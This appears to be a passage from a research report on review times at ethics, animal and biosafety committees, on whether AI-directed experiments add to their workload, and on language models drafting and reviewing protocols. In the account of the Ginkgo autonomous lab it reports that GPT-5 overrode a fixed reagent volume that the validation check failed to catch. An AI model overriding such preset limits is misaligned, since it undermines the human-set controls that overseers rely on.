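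Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* reports a median of 22 days for full-board reviews in the third quarter of 2026, but there were only nine reviews, and they took from 1 to 109 days. The main American accreditor of ethics programs reports a median of 42 days for full-board approval, according to Indiana University.

British ethics committees are fast and consistent. The Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026) gives median review times of 29 days for commercial studies and 28 for others. Low-risk studies on a quicker route still took 20 days, and substantial amendments took 19. According to the Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026), the number of studies reviewed fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2025, but the median review time fell by only two or three days. Ethics review is only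 part of the approval a study needs to run in the National Health Service in England and Wales. The whole approval took a median of 78 days for commercial studies and 71 for others in early 2026, according to the Authority's *HRA and HCRW Approval*.

The table also includes data for a small American campus, from UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), and for a New Zealand health ethics committee, from the University of Auckland's *Auckland Health Research Ethics Committee (AHREC) Service level report*.

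| Institution and review | Period | Sample | Days | Kind of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WashU, animal protocols | Fiscal 2023 | Not stated | 37 (average) | Probably calendar |
| WashU, animal protocols | Fiscal 2026 | Not stated | 49 (average) | Probably calendar |
| WashU, animal amendments | Fiscal 2026 | Not stated | 12 (average) | Probably calendar |
| Indiana University, Bloomington, animal protocols | Fiscal 2024 | 30 | 19 to 57 (quarterly medians) | Probably calendar |
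| Indiana University, Bloomington, biosafety, full committee | Fiscal 2024 | 10 | 57 median, 88 mean | Probably calendar |
| Indiana University, Bloomington, biosafety officer | Fiscal 2024 | 22 | 26 median, 36 mean | Probably calendar |
| Mount Sinai, ethics, full board | 2025 | 150 | 73 median, 93 mean | Probably calendar |
| Mount Sinai, ethics, expedited | 2025 | 773 | 45 median, 64 mean | Probably calendar |
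| Boston University, ethics, full board | Third quarter 2026 | 9 | 22 median | Probably calendar |
| Boston University, ethics, expedited | Third quarter 2026 | 32 | 5 median | Probably calendar |
| UCCS, ethics, exempt and expedited | Fiscal 2026 | 195, including a few full-board | 12.5 mean | Working |
| University of Auckland, health ethics | 2025 | 321 | 73 median, 96 mean | Probably calendar |
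| Health Research Authority, UK ethics committees | 2025 | 3,990 | 28 to 29 median | Calendar |
| Home Office, British animal project licences | 2024 | 472 granted | 40, or 55 if complex (targets) | Working |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Approval times usually run from the day the researcher submits the application, so they exclude the time spent writing it. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* reports that hospitals in an American genomics network spent an average of 100 days preparing their ethics applications, then waited an average of 39 working days for approval. The fastest approval followed several years of discussions with the ethics board's leaders, which were not included in the approval time.

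The British target for ethics review runs from the receipt of a valid application, so time spent fixing an invalid one does not count. When new trial regulations took effect in April 2026, the Health Research Authority changed its reporting to better show the time sponsors experience. It warned that reported timelines might look longer for a while, even though reviews would be no slower.

Most of the approval time may be spent waiting for investigators to answer the committee. In *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)*, a study of a new ethics committee, 222 protocols took an average of 56 days to approve. More than 90% needed corrections or further information, and investigators took an average of 36 days to reply. The committee took 16 days to hold its first review, 7 to send its comments and 3 to give final approval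 after receiving a reply. Florida State University's *ACUC Review Time Data* attributes three unusually long waits for animal protocols, of 93, 137 and 178 working days, to slow replies from investigators.

Institutions also review different mixes of studies. At UCCS, 67% of the reviews were of exempt studies and only 3% went to the full board, so a cancer researcher can learn very little from its short average. Even for the same study, the wait can depend mostly on which committee reviews it. For *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, researchers sent one protocol to 19 ethics committees and a second one to 16. No committee objected to either study, but the time to a final vote ranged from 0 to 130 days, with an overall median of 38.5.

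A committee's approval times can also vary from year to year. In the University of Michigan's *U-M HRPP Metrics* (2025), the typical full-committee time at the medical school's boards fell from 64 days in fiscal 2019 to 39 in 2024, then rose to 57 in 2025. A few very slow cases can pull the mean far above the median, as they did in Indiana's ten biosafety registrations. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher will experience, but someone planning a project also needs to know how long the slow cases take.

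All these figures come from institutions willing to publish them. A committee that takes six months has little reason to publish that fact, and a committee that keeps no records has no figures to publish, so typical waits may be longer than the table suggests. Published figures could occasionally overstate typical waits instead, since Auckland began its reports after researchers asked for better information about waiting times.

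### The delay per experiment

Let A be the wait for the first approval, m the number of amendments that hold up the work, a the wait for each amendment, and N the number of experiments that the approval covers. The average delay per experiment is

(A + m × a) / N

Using WashU's figures for 2026, suppose a laboratory waits 49 days for its protocol and 29 days for each of six later amendments. The total wait is 49 + 6 × 29 = 223 days, which averages about 0.37 days (nine hours) per experiment over 600 experiments, or 22.3 days per experiment over 10.

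The table shows the delay per experiment for different numbers of experiments and types of amendment. The middle column matches the earlier example of a mouse protocol that covered about 75 experiments.

| | 10 experiments | 75 experiments | 600 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amendments | 4.9 days | 0.7 days | 0.08 days |
| Six amendments verified by a veterinarian (5.5 days each) | 8.2 days | 1.1 days | 0.14 days |
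| Six amendments reviewed by a member or the committee (29 days each) | 22.3 days | 3.0 days | 0.37 days |

The laboratory with 10 experiments would save 1.2 days per experiment if approvals took 37 days, as they did in 2023. It would save 14.1 days per experiment if a veterinarian handled its six amendments instead of the committee. A laboratory can therefore save more time by writing a protocol that needs few amendments than by finding a faster committee.

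Broad protocols matter most for an AI system that chooses each experiment after seeing the last result. If every experiment after the first needed its own 29-day amendment, 75 experiments would involve about six years of waiting, twice as long as an animal protocol lasts. A scientist with a fixed list of experiments could submit all the amendments together, but the AI system could not, because each proposal would depend on the previous result.

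The formula gives an average wait that doesn't match any single experiment's. The first experiment waits seven weeks, the next hundred may not wait at all, and then an amendment stops the work for a month.

### When approval adds no time

Some approvals add no delay because they run alongside other work. Suppose the laboratory orders a special strain of mouse that takes 56 days to arrive, and submits its protocol the same day. If the committee approves the protocol in 49 days, the approval adds no delay, because the mice have not arrived yet. If approval takes 73 days, it adds 17. In general, the first approval adds A minus the other preparation time, or zero if the preparation takes longer. An amendment also adds no delay if the laboratory has other approved experiments to run while it waits. If neither the first approval nor the amendments add any delay, the delay per experiment is zero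 whether the approval covers 10 experiments or 600.

Approvals can still cause delays when the average approval time is shorter than the preparation time. If half the protocols took 28 days and half took 70, the average would still be 49, but each protocol in the slow half would hold up the laboratory by 14 days. A laboratory that already has its mice, equipment and reagents has nothing to prepare while it waits for approval. This will often be true of an automated laboratory working on one problem for years, so approvals will delay it more than they delay a laboratory starting from nothing.

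Clinical trials have many other steps that can take longer than the ethics review. A study of 218 cancer trials found that IRB approval took less than a quarter of the time needed to start a trial. In Britain, 99% of trials that went through combined review in February 2026 got approval within the target time, usually 60 days, according to the UK government's *UK Clinical Research Delivery key performance indicators*. But in September 2025, only 58% of studies opened to recruitment within 60 days of their approval letter. Faster approval would still bring forward any step that has to wait for it, but it wouldn't shorten delays caused by unsigned contracts.

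### What shortens review

Removing duplicate work seems to speed up approval. Fontanesi, Magit and colleagues (2018), in *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board*, studied thousands of applications at the University of California San Diego. One of its ethics committees took a median of 53 days to approve large commercial trials, significantly longer than the others. The committee was repeating the scientific review of trials that the FDA had already examined extensively and whose protocols the university could not change. After the university gave the chair extra training and figures on the committee's performance, the committee's median matched those of the others. Because the university made both changes together, and an unusually slow committee may improve by chance, the study can't show how much of the gain came from ending the duplication.

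Ethics boards often have to wait for other reviews, such as those by biosafety and radiation committees. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 807 trials that five University of California campuses approved in 2014. At three campuses, only 15% of trials needed three or more of these other reviews, and the median approval took 58 days. At the other two, half of the trials did, and the median was 85 days. The difference persisted for similar trials under the same university-wide policies, which suggests that some campuses asked for reviews that others considered unnecessary.

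Trials that needed a biosafety review were among the slowest, taking a median of 81 days to get ethics approval across the five campuses. That total includes more than the biosafety committee's review, and gene therapy trials may be slow for other reasons as well.

Caligiuri and colleagues found that approvals took longer where each employee handled more protocols, and less time where more of the staff had professional certification. In San Diego, new applications per employee rose only from 69 to 72 between 2013 and 2016, while the median time for staff to check an application almost doubled, from 13 days to 25. A small increase in workload can cause much longer delays when an office is already near its limit, but such a large change probably had other causes as well.

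During the five-campus study, each ethics director received a monthly report on their campus's data. The median approval time fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third, but the real improvement was probably smaller, because the study included only trials that campuses both received and approved in 2014. The quarters must refer to submission dates, since a trial received in 2014 could not have waited 103 days by the end of March. A trial submitted in January therefore had almost a year to win approval and enter the data, while one submitted in September had only about four months, so the slowest trials from the third quarter are missing.

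The simplest way to speed up an application is to review it first. During the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization's ethics committee approved new studies in an average of 15 working days, according to *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies*. *Establishment of a pediatric COVID-19 biorepository* reports that when Massachusetts General Hospital gave priority to Covid-19 research in March 2020, one project received ethics approval in 2 days and biosafety approval within 2 weeks. But a committee cannot review every application first, and other researchers may have waited longer.

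Relying on another institution's review does not necessarily save much time. Studies at Mount Sinai that used an outside ethics board took a median of 82 days to receive their determination letter, compared with 73 days for Mount Sinai's own full-board reviews. The studies sent to outside boards may have been more complicated, but the hospital also still had to do its own checks. The single-board rule that HHS is considering might shorten the wait less than its supporters hope.

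The licence form that NC3Rs proposes for British animal research is a quarter shorter, which would give reviewers less to read. Approval time would not necessarily fall by a quarter, because much of the delay may come from applications waiting in a queue or being sent back for changes.

### Is faster review worse?

Researchers have measured the speed of review much more often than its quality. Caligiuri and colleagues did not try to define a good review, and they note that a delay can be appropriate because some protocols need revision. Fontanesi and colleagues likewise warn that a trial may need to pause if it has too few participants to answer its question. At Boston University, 91% of the investigators who answered a survey in the first half of 2026 found the review time acceptable, and 98% agreed that the board had focused appropriately on protecting participants. Investigators can judge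 whether a review was a nuisance, but they are unlikely to notice a risk that both they and the board missed.

The effect on quality probably depends on which part of the wait an institution removes. A month in a queue before a meeting does not improve an application, nor does a second committee repeating a finished review. The review might suffer if one reader replaces ten, particularly if that reader has no experience with the method, or if a reader gets an hour for a protocol that needs a day. WashU's figure of 29 days for a committee amendment does not measure how many hours anyone spent reading it.

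A slow review isn't necessarily careful, either. The committees that took up to 130 days to review the same two protocols reached the same verdict as those that answered almost immediately, although they may have asked for different changes.

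## Do AI-proposed experiments give the committees more work?

AI-proposed experiments have probably not given committees much more work so far, although no study seems to have measured the effect. Committees review new protocols, amendments and renewals, and an AI system can choose thousands of experiments without requiring any of these. A laboratory has to go back to its committee only when its work goes beyond an existing approval.

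A laboratory needs at most one amendment for each experiment that falls outside its approval. If it runs 36,000 experiments and one in a thousand falls outside, it needs at most 36 amendments. If they all fit, it needs none. Indiana University's Bloomington campus completed 375 biosafety submissions in fiscal 2024, and only 30 of them went to the full committee. An extra 36 amendments every six months would raise the total by about a fifth. If all of them needed a committee meeting, they would more than triple the committee's caseload.

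### Approvals in recent AI-directed experiments

The figure of 36,000 comes from a project described by Smith, Wong and colleagues in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals, without living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts, robots mixed the reactions on plastic plates, and the results went back to the model for the next round. In six months the system tested 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The best one made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

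Very little of this work would have needed a committee's review. The NIH guidelines exempt protein synthesis in cell extract, which covers all 36,000 reactions and the later tests of one recipe on twelve other proteins. Ginkgo's staff built the DNA template in a K-12 strain of *E. coli*, work that is normally exempt too. They made the extract from BL21 cells grown in five-liter vessels, which would have required only a notice to Ginkgo's institutional biosafety committee (IBC) if the guidelines applied to the company. The paper's main text mentions no biosafety committee or other outside review. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) refers biosecurity questions to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous model capabilities that does not cover the approval of particular experiments.

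People controlled the experiments mainly by setting limits in advance. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, and a validation program rejected any design that used an unlisted reagent or a forbidden volume. Because some designs failed this check, the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as were needed. In the main rounds, two of 480 plates had serious flaws that the program missed. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, and the team then tightened the check. GPT-5 also proposed adding more than 20 reagents to the list, and people decided which to buy. That step most resembles an amendment, although the decision depended mainly on whether a supplier sold the reagent.

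Approving every recipe would have required about 280 decisions per working day, compared with four or five for approving whole plates. One person could have managed the plate approvals, but the work would have stopped whenever that person was away.

A project on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, involved far fewer experiments but raised harder questions for a committee. Stanford scientists gave an AI model a natural phage, ΦX174, as a starting point and had it write new genomes (Stanford University, 2026). They synthesized nearly 300 and tested them against *E. coli*. According to CAS, a scientific information service, 16 produced viable viruses, and a mixture of these killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage. ΦX174 normally grows in a harmless *E. coli* strain outside the K-12 exemption, so the NIH guidelines would probably have required only a notice.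 Stanford requires its laboratories to get the committee's approval before starting any non-exempt work of this kind, though one registration could cover all the genomes.

In other projects, an AI system proposes a few experiments and people carry them out. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, reported that its AI system Robin had proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Scientists tested Robin's suggestions on cultured human retinal cells. Adding an existing drug to unmodified cells involves no recombinant DNA, so the NIH guidelines do not apply.

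*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes a similar case with human immune cells. GPT-5 Pro interpreted an immunology laboratory's data and suggested follow-up tests, such as adding the sugar mannose to see if it reversed an effect. It also predicted that briefly exposing T cells to a compound that interferes with sugar metabolism would make engineered versions better at killing cancer cells. A laboratory that engineers T cells with a viral vector usually needs IBC approval for the vector, but changing the timing of a sugar treatment is unlikely to require an amendment to that approval.

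The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, plans a project more like Ginkgo's. According to PNNL (2026), a researcher will give an AI system 13 experimental variables, and the system will generate many thousands of possible experiments and pick 300. A robot will run each of them three times, on 12 plates in total. If the variables are things like nutrients and temperature, all 300 experiments could fit under one registration.

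### How AI could add to the load

A laboratory can run more experiments under its existing protocol, but a new laboratory needs a new protocol for a committee to review. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, expects AI to increase the volume and speed of biological work and to bring in more people, including some in under-resourced laboratories. Committees would receive more submissions from newcomers at institutions that have a committee. Hobbyists and many companies would not add to the work, because no committee oversees them. Government laboratories are also expanding. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Breakthrough AI-Driven Biotechnology Platform at PNNL* calls the platform a prototype for a larger automated facility for studying microbes.

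The workload of ethics boards depends mostly on the number of new trials. AI-focused companies and their partners had brought 75 molecules into trials by 2023. Even if each molecule went through several trials, the total would be small compared with the 3,990 studies that British ethics committees reviewed in 2025 alone.

AI proposals may lead to more amendments, because a system that knows the literature of many fields may suggest an organism or method that the laboratory has never used. A case at Kent State University, in which AI played no reported part, shows how much work one amendment can cause. According to the biosafety committee's minutes, a laboratory whose earlier research had been exempt asked in July 2025 to add a lentiviral vector for making a protein in mammalian cells. The committee postponed its decision until someone had inspected the laboratory. It approved the amendment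 at a second meeting in August, on condition that the laboratory answer two remaining comments.

Whether a proposal needs an amendment also depends on how the committee wrote the approval. The December 2025 minutes from a National Cancer Institute campus in Frederick, Maryland, published by NIH (2025), list amendments to add cell lines, bacterial toxins, human samples and "drug candidates". If every new drug candidate needs an amendment, a system like Robin could create the need for many amendments. In comments that ABSA International collected from biosafety professionals, one person complained that researchers who use low-risk viral vectors in mice must return to the full committee whenever they change the inserted gene. Another replied that staff could approve such a change if the vector was similar to earlier ones and the risk assessment stayed the same. If an AI system picked a new gene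 every day, requiring full committee review of each change would make the project unworkable, whereas letting staff approve the changes would give them a form to process each day.

Each submission could take longer to review even if the number of submissions stays the same. The phages had a natural parent, ΦX174, which infects only certain *E. coli*. A committee could start from what biologists know about ΦX174 and ask whether a new genome might infect anything else. But the mixture of new phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, so the parent is an imperfect guide to what its designed descendants can infect. A committee would have even less information about a genome written without a template.

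One commenter in the ABSA survey wanted institutions to write a safety data sheet for every engineered "mystery agent" before work begins, instead of relying on data about the original proteins. For the phage project, this could have required nearly 300 sheets, most of them for genomes that produced no virus. It would be more practical to test small amounts under stricter containment first, then write assessments for the 16 that worked. The workload could still grow quickly with larger genomes. CAS expects the number of designs that researchers must build and screen to rise much faster than the cost of computing.

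### What holds it down

Exemptions keep the most repetitive work away from committees, but institutions can undo this by reviewing exempt work anyway. In the 2019 staffing survey *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, most respondents said their IBC reviewed more hazards than the NIH guidelines require. One meeting agenda of Georgia Tech's committee included an exempt registration at the lowest containment level. A committee under pressure from AI-driven laboratories could therefore drop some reviews without a change in federal rules. In September 2025, Kent State's committee voted to limit its reviews to recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids.

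An approval can also be broad. The Georgia Tech registration covers the use of recombinant DNA throughout one professor's laboratory, which researchers call an umbrella protocol. At NIH's own laboratories, a single registration for developing cancer immunotherapies replaced nine earlier ones (NIH 2025). It covers engineered T cells, engineered macrophages (another type of immune cell), toxins attached to antibodies, and antibodies that bind two targets. PNNL's committee voted 10–0 for a registration to make nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against various target proteins. Another PNNL registration, up for renewal in October 2025, was for small proteins "with designed sequences". An AI system could supply new sequences for either PNNL project for years without an extra submission, as long as the targets and the host stayed within the registration's description.

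Delegation reduces the committee's share of the remaining work. In six monthly meetings from June to November 2025, Kent State's committee considered four submissions, one of them twice, and had nothing to review at two meetings. The minutes list another eight protocols and amendments that staff had approved administratively, including one that added new vectors without significantly changing the risk. One commenter in the ABSA survey said their committee's chair thought a designated member or the biosafety officer could handle 75% of its work. That institution does little high-risk research, so the share that could be delegated would be lower at a large medical school. NIH's draft policy would allow more delegation of this kind.

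Committees review fewer renewals when approvals last longer. Kent State extended its approvals to three years, and SUNY ESF (2025), an environmental science college in New York, adopted five-year approvals with annual reports. Under the three-year maximum in NIH's draft, the college would have to review renewals more often.

All these measures save committee time by making it less likely that anyone outside the laboratory sees a given experiment. The white paper *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* warns that significant risks often emerge between formal reviews, when researchers adjust, scale up or repeat experiments within an approved protocol. It proposes reassessing work at important transitions. GovAI similarly wants automated laboratories to have stop conditions, under which an experiment halts until someone reviews it. A condition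 such as "stop if a phage infects a strain outside the approved list" could catch a surprising result without requiring approval of the other 299 genomes. It would also create new work for committees or biosafety staff, who would have to be available when the experiment stopped.

### What the records show so far

The few available counts show no clear surge. Washington University in St. Louis received almost exactly as many animal submissions in fiscal 2026 as in 2023. British ethics committees reviewed about a quarter fewer studies in 2025 than in 2018. AI has evidently not overwhelmed either system with submissions, though changes in funding, staffing or other factors could have hidden an effect.

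The biosafety records provide less evidence. PNNL's committee had five registrations to review in July 2025 and eight that October, which is far too little data to show a trend. Stanford's committee has at least two panels, according to Stanford University's *Panel 2 Minutes of Meeting April 15, 2026* (2026), but a university with a large medical school could need them even if AI added no work.

In its formal recommendations to NIH in March 2026, ABSA asked for delegated review and for funding comparable to that of animal committees and ethics boards, but did not mention AI. In an attached comment, one contributor says that biosafety rules should account for future synthetic biology "potentially driven by AI", in which people have limited oversight of how a product works. The concern is about harder cases, and the commenter gives no sign that applications are already accumulating. The consultation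 was about reducing the burden on biosafety professionals, so it would have been a natural place for them to say if they were struggling with a large volume of AI-generated work.

The committees report being short of staff. Commenters describe programs with "skeletal" budgets and safety duties added to people's existing jobs. IBCs have less staff support than animal committees or ethics boards, so they would probably struggle first if AI increased submissions to all three. But every animal protocol limits the number of animals, so an AI-driven laboratory would have to return to its committee fairly soon even with a broad protocol, like the one for 600 diabetic mice.

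To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need several years of submission counts from the same institutions, broken down by type (new protocol, amendment or renewal) and by whether staff or the committee handled them. They would also need the hours reviewers spent, because counts would not show whether cases had become harder. The most informative comparison would follow laboratories before and after they began using AI to choose experiments, alongside similar laboratories that did not use it. The registration document that the NIH guidelines require does not record who or what proposed the work, so someone would have to add that question or survey the investigators.

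Public minutes provide some evidence of the committees' workload. For example, Rockefeller University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes* lists four meetings between July 2025 and January 2026. But the posting rule covers only meetings since June 2025, when some laboratories were already using AI, so many institutions have no public baseline from before then. Minutes can also be redacted. Sandia National Laboratories' *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes October 2025* (2026) records a 9–0 vote to renew a protocol called "Phage Foundry" but redacts the experimental details, so a reader cannot tell whether AI designed any of the phages.

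The NIH policy could also make any effect of AI on the committees' workload harder to detect. If the final version takes effect in 2027 and requires review of work that is now exempt, submissions will rise even at institutions where nobody uses AI.

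## Can language models draft and review research protocols?

Language models can write a passable first draft of a research protocol and find many of the faults that would make a committee send one back. It is much less certain whether they can judge a protocol. Researchers have mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025 on a handful of documents, nearly always from research on people. Current models are considerably better, so their error rates are probably lower than those reported below, though they may still make the same kinds of error.

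Institutions have a financial reason to want help from language models. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* cites published figures from the main accreditor of American ethics programs, which put the annual budget of an ethics board (IRB) between about $295,000 and $2.5 million, depending on its staff and number of studies. One leading academic center told the authors that its board cost about $4.5 million in 2024.

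### Drafting the application

The IRB Draft Generator is a generative AI tool that drafts research protocols. A researcher enters a short description of the study, its hypothesis, the criteria for including and excluding participants, and the type of design. The tool then searches PubMed, a database of medical papers, and writes a draft. Its developers report that it can produce substantial parts of an application, but nobody has independently checked this.

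The literature search is a weak point, because a tool may read only the free abstracts of papers or cite papers that do not exist. Federal investigators concluded that Ellen Roche, a volunteer in a trial at Johns Hopkins University, died partly because of an inadequate review of what was already known about the drug's risks. No AI was involved, but an investigator who trusts an AI's fluent summary could easily make the same mistake.

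Drafting consent forms looks like a better use of language models. Researchers have reported that a chatbot can write more readable forms than people do, but they compared forms for common surgical procedures. Those forms do not have to explain why a computer will assign the patient to a treatment at random, or how little is known about a new drug.

*Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology* (2026) found that a human-written proposal was still better than those written by language models. Every human scorer gave it a 5 for both accuracy and comprehensiveness. Among the models, the scorers rated ChatGPT-o1 the most accurate and Llama 3.1 the least. However, the models were compared with a single excellent human proposal, and an ordinary applicant might not have beaten ChatGPT-o1.

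Applicants can tell little about a tool's quality from its name. In a preliminary report from 2024, Kwon and colleagues assessed 42 AI applications for preparing research protocols. Only four had any training specific to ethics boards, and one of those was trained on a single approved consent form. Only five could describe what a board does, what research it reviews and what a consent form normally has to contain.

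Even a good general model will not know an institution's local arrangements. San Diego State University's guidance *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* warns that AI-written consent forms often send participants with concerns to the wrong office. Such mistakes lead to more reviewer comments and sometimes to extra rounds of revision, so saving a few hours of drafting can delay approval by weeks.

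Thomas Harter, who chairs an ethics board at a Midwestern health system, said that members now ask of some protocols, "Who wrote this?" (Kusterbeck, 2025, *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*). They concluded that AI had written several because the documents did not follow the institution's usual format. This does not show how common AI-written protocols are, since one in the right format would not stand out.

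Animal researchers can also get help from AI tools, but there seems to be no good test of the resulting protocols. *Guidelines needed* argues that AI is useful there only for standard wording and formatting. It also argues that an application is supposed to show that the research team has thought through the ethics of its own study. In practice, a researcher who has copied a humane endpoint from a chatbot may not know what to look for when a mouse starts to decline.

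### What tests of AI reviewers have found

The simplest task for an AI reviewer is to find a statement in a document and report it correctly. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on a Japanese research protocol and consent form, running each task ten times. One assessor compared the output with the originals. Both models reported the design, risks and benefits correctly every time. GPT-4o got the objectives and background fully right in eight runs and GPT-4 in three, and the other runs were partly right. One error was shortening "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab", which refers to the original drug rather than the biosimilar that "BS" marks in Japan.

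GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants in all ten runs when given detailed instructions, but between three and eight when given ordinary prompts. Some of the additions, such as the protection of personal information, are things researchers owe participants anyway. A board that relied on the longer list would weigh the risks against exaggerated benefits. Fukataki and colleagues did not compare the models with a human board.

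*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* set a slightly harder task, checking participant information sheets from six clinical trial applications against the standards of Britain's Health Research Authority. Each model answered 32 standard queries, and two blinded reviewers assessed the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate, found the most departures from the guidance and invented the least. It took about 7 minutes, compared with 14 for ChatGPT-4o and 23 for Microsoft Copilot. The reviewers rated 78% of Claude's answers "very good", against 57% and 45% for the other two. Although six applications are enough to rank the three products, they can't show how often the best one would miss something serious.

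A more recent tool helps people decide whether consent forms from old trials allow researchers to reuse the data. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (2026), GPT-4.1 averaged 80% to 82% accuracy across the items it checked. The human evaluators, who were also co-authors, had several years' experience of such reviews. At that level of accuracy, if a form had ten items and the errors were independent, the tool would get every item right on only about 13% of forms.

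A University of Pittsburgh team tested whether models from OpenAI and Google could find common errors in animal research protocols submitted to the university's animal care and use committee (IACUC). *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* reports an average precision of 80% or higher, which means that on average at least four in five of the problems the models flagged were real. Precision does not measure how many problems a model misses. Suppose a set of protocols contains 200 errors and a tool raises 100 flags, 80 of them correct. Its precision is 80%, but it has missed 120 errors. The Pittsburgh models also struggled with tables, including those that classify the animals' pain and distress, which is a large part of what an animal committee examines. Human experts still read every protocol after the AI check.

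None of these tasks required a model to notice a problem that was not on a list. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) came closer to testing that. It used a real 1,700-word proposal for a study that would collect YouTube and TikTok beauty-product videos aimed at or made by young girls. Two trained ethicists reviewed the proposal, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times.

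One ethicist raised five issues and the other ten, but they had only three in common: privacy, biased data and the vulnerability of the children. All ten AI reports covered those three. All ten also discussed whether the researchers could justify not asking for consent, which only one ethicist raised. Seven mentioned data security, which neither ethicist raised. The agreement is less impressive because the instructions to both the ethicists and the models suggested consent, privacy and vulnerable groups as topics.

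One ethicist questioned whether the project counted as research on human subjects, but no AI report did. The answer helps determine whether a study needs a board's review, and the university's own board had classed the proposal as exempt. Both models averaged 7.6 issues per report, which Hey and colleagues attribute more to the typical length of a chatbot's answer than to the proposal. The models might therefore raise about as many ethical concerns about a harmless study as about a troubling one.

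Better prompts help models review protocols. In *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024), mentioning data ethics beforehand improved GPT's feedback on flawed protocols. *EthicAlly* (2025), which presents a prototype ethics adviser built on Claude, cites earlier tests in which a specific follow-up question usually corrected a model's oversight, but a reviewer who knows which question to ask has already spotted the gap.

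Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of biosafety review. Language models have outscored experienced virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures, so they may know enough biology for the task. But a biosafety committee (IBC) also has to judge the staff's training, the equipment and the plan for a spill, and the protocol may describe these inaccurately.

### A typical system, and where it goes wrong

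General chatbots have little information about a particular university's policies, so developers connect them to a searchable collection of documents. In 2025 Mann and colleagues proposed such a system, nicknamed Chat-IRB, for ethics boards. Suppose an animal committee has a similar system, and the laboratory with the 600 diabetic mice asks to inject its compounds instead of giving them by mouth.

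1. Before any application arrives, staff load the federal rules, the university's policies and the committee's past decisions. Software cuts these into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. For each item on a checklist, such as whether the change adds a new procedure, the software retrieves the most relevant passages from the rules and from the laboratory's documents.
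3. The language model answers the item using those passages, and quotes them.
4. The model combines its answers into a draft determination. It might recommend that a veterinarian verify the change, and suggest two questions for the researcher.
5. A person accepts, edits or rejects the draft.

If the model misreads a passage, the reviewer can catch the error in seconds because the quotation is next to the answer. An out-of-date policy is harder to spot, but an experienced committee member may recognize it. Committees often disagree about the same protocol, so a tool that follows past decisions may make one committee more consistent without making its decisions right.

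A failed search is much harder to notice. The laboratory's protocol might mention in an appendix that some of the compounds damage tissue when injected. If the software does not retrieve that sentence, the draft will omit the warning and still read smoothly. The reviewer would have to read the whole protocol to catch the omission, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Longer passages don't solve this. In the test on old consent forms, quadrupling the passage length raised average accuracy by only two percentage points.

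The most damaging error may be sending the application to the wrong reviewer. If the draft treats the injections as a routine change when they are a new procedure, the application goes to a veterinarian instead of the committee members who might have objected, and the person at step 5 becomes the only safeguard.

### Who uses these tools

Universities have been most open about tools for applicants. App State, a public university in North Carolina, offers a proofreading tool for ethics applications that runs on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The university tells researchers that the tool does not replace official review. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* encourages research teams to use AI and supplies prompts, but holds the teams accountable for whatever they submit.

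Committees and the companies that run them have disclosed less. Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* argues that algorithms cannot take over decisions that depend on values and context. Advarra, whose head of biosafety co-wrote *Guidelines needed*, earns its income from reviews by people, but it would also profit if those reviews became cheaper to produce. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reports that critics worry about how commercial boards would use the technology, because those boards have a reason to put efficiency first.

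FDA finished a pilot of AI-assisted scientific review in the spring of 2025, and in June it gave staff across the agency an assistant called Elsa. FDA said reviewers were already using Elsa to speed up their work on clinical protocols. In July, employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that do not exist. A reviewer will discover an invented study by looking it up, but may not object to a protocol if Elsa's summary leaves out a real hazard. A first trial can begin after thirty days if FDA has not objected.

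When *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* appeared in January 2026, there was almost no official guidance on what a committee may delegate to AI. The authors had no evidence that any committee had given AI a vote, but they want the rules to state that software cannot vote or count toward a quorum. They would let AI check that an application is complete once a person has decided which kind of review it needs.

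### Confidential documents, and AI reading AI

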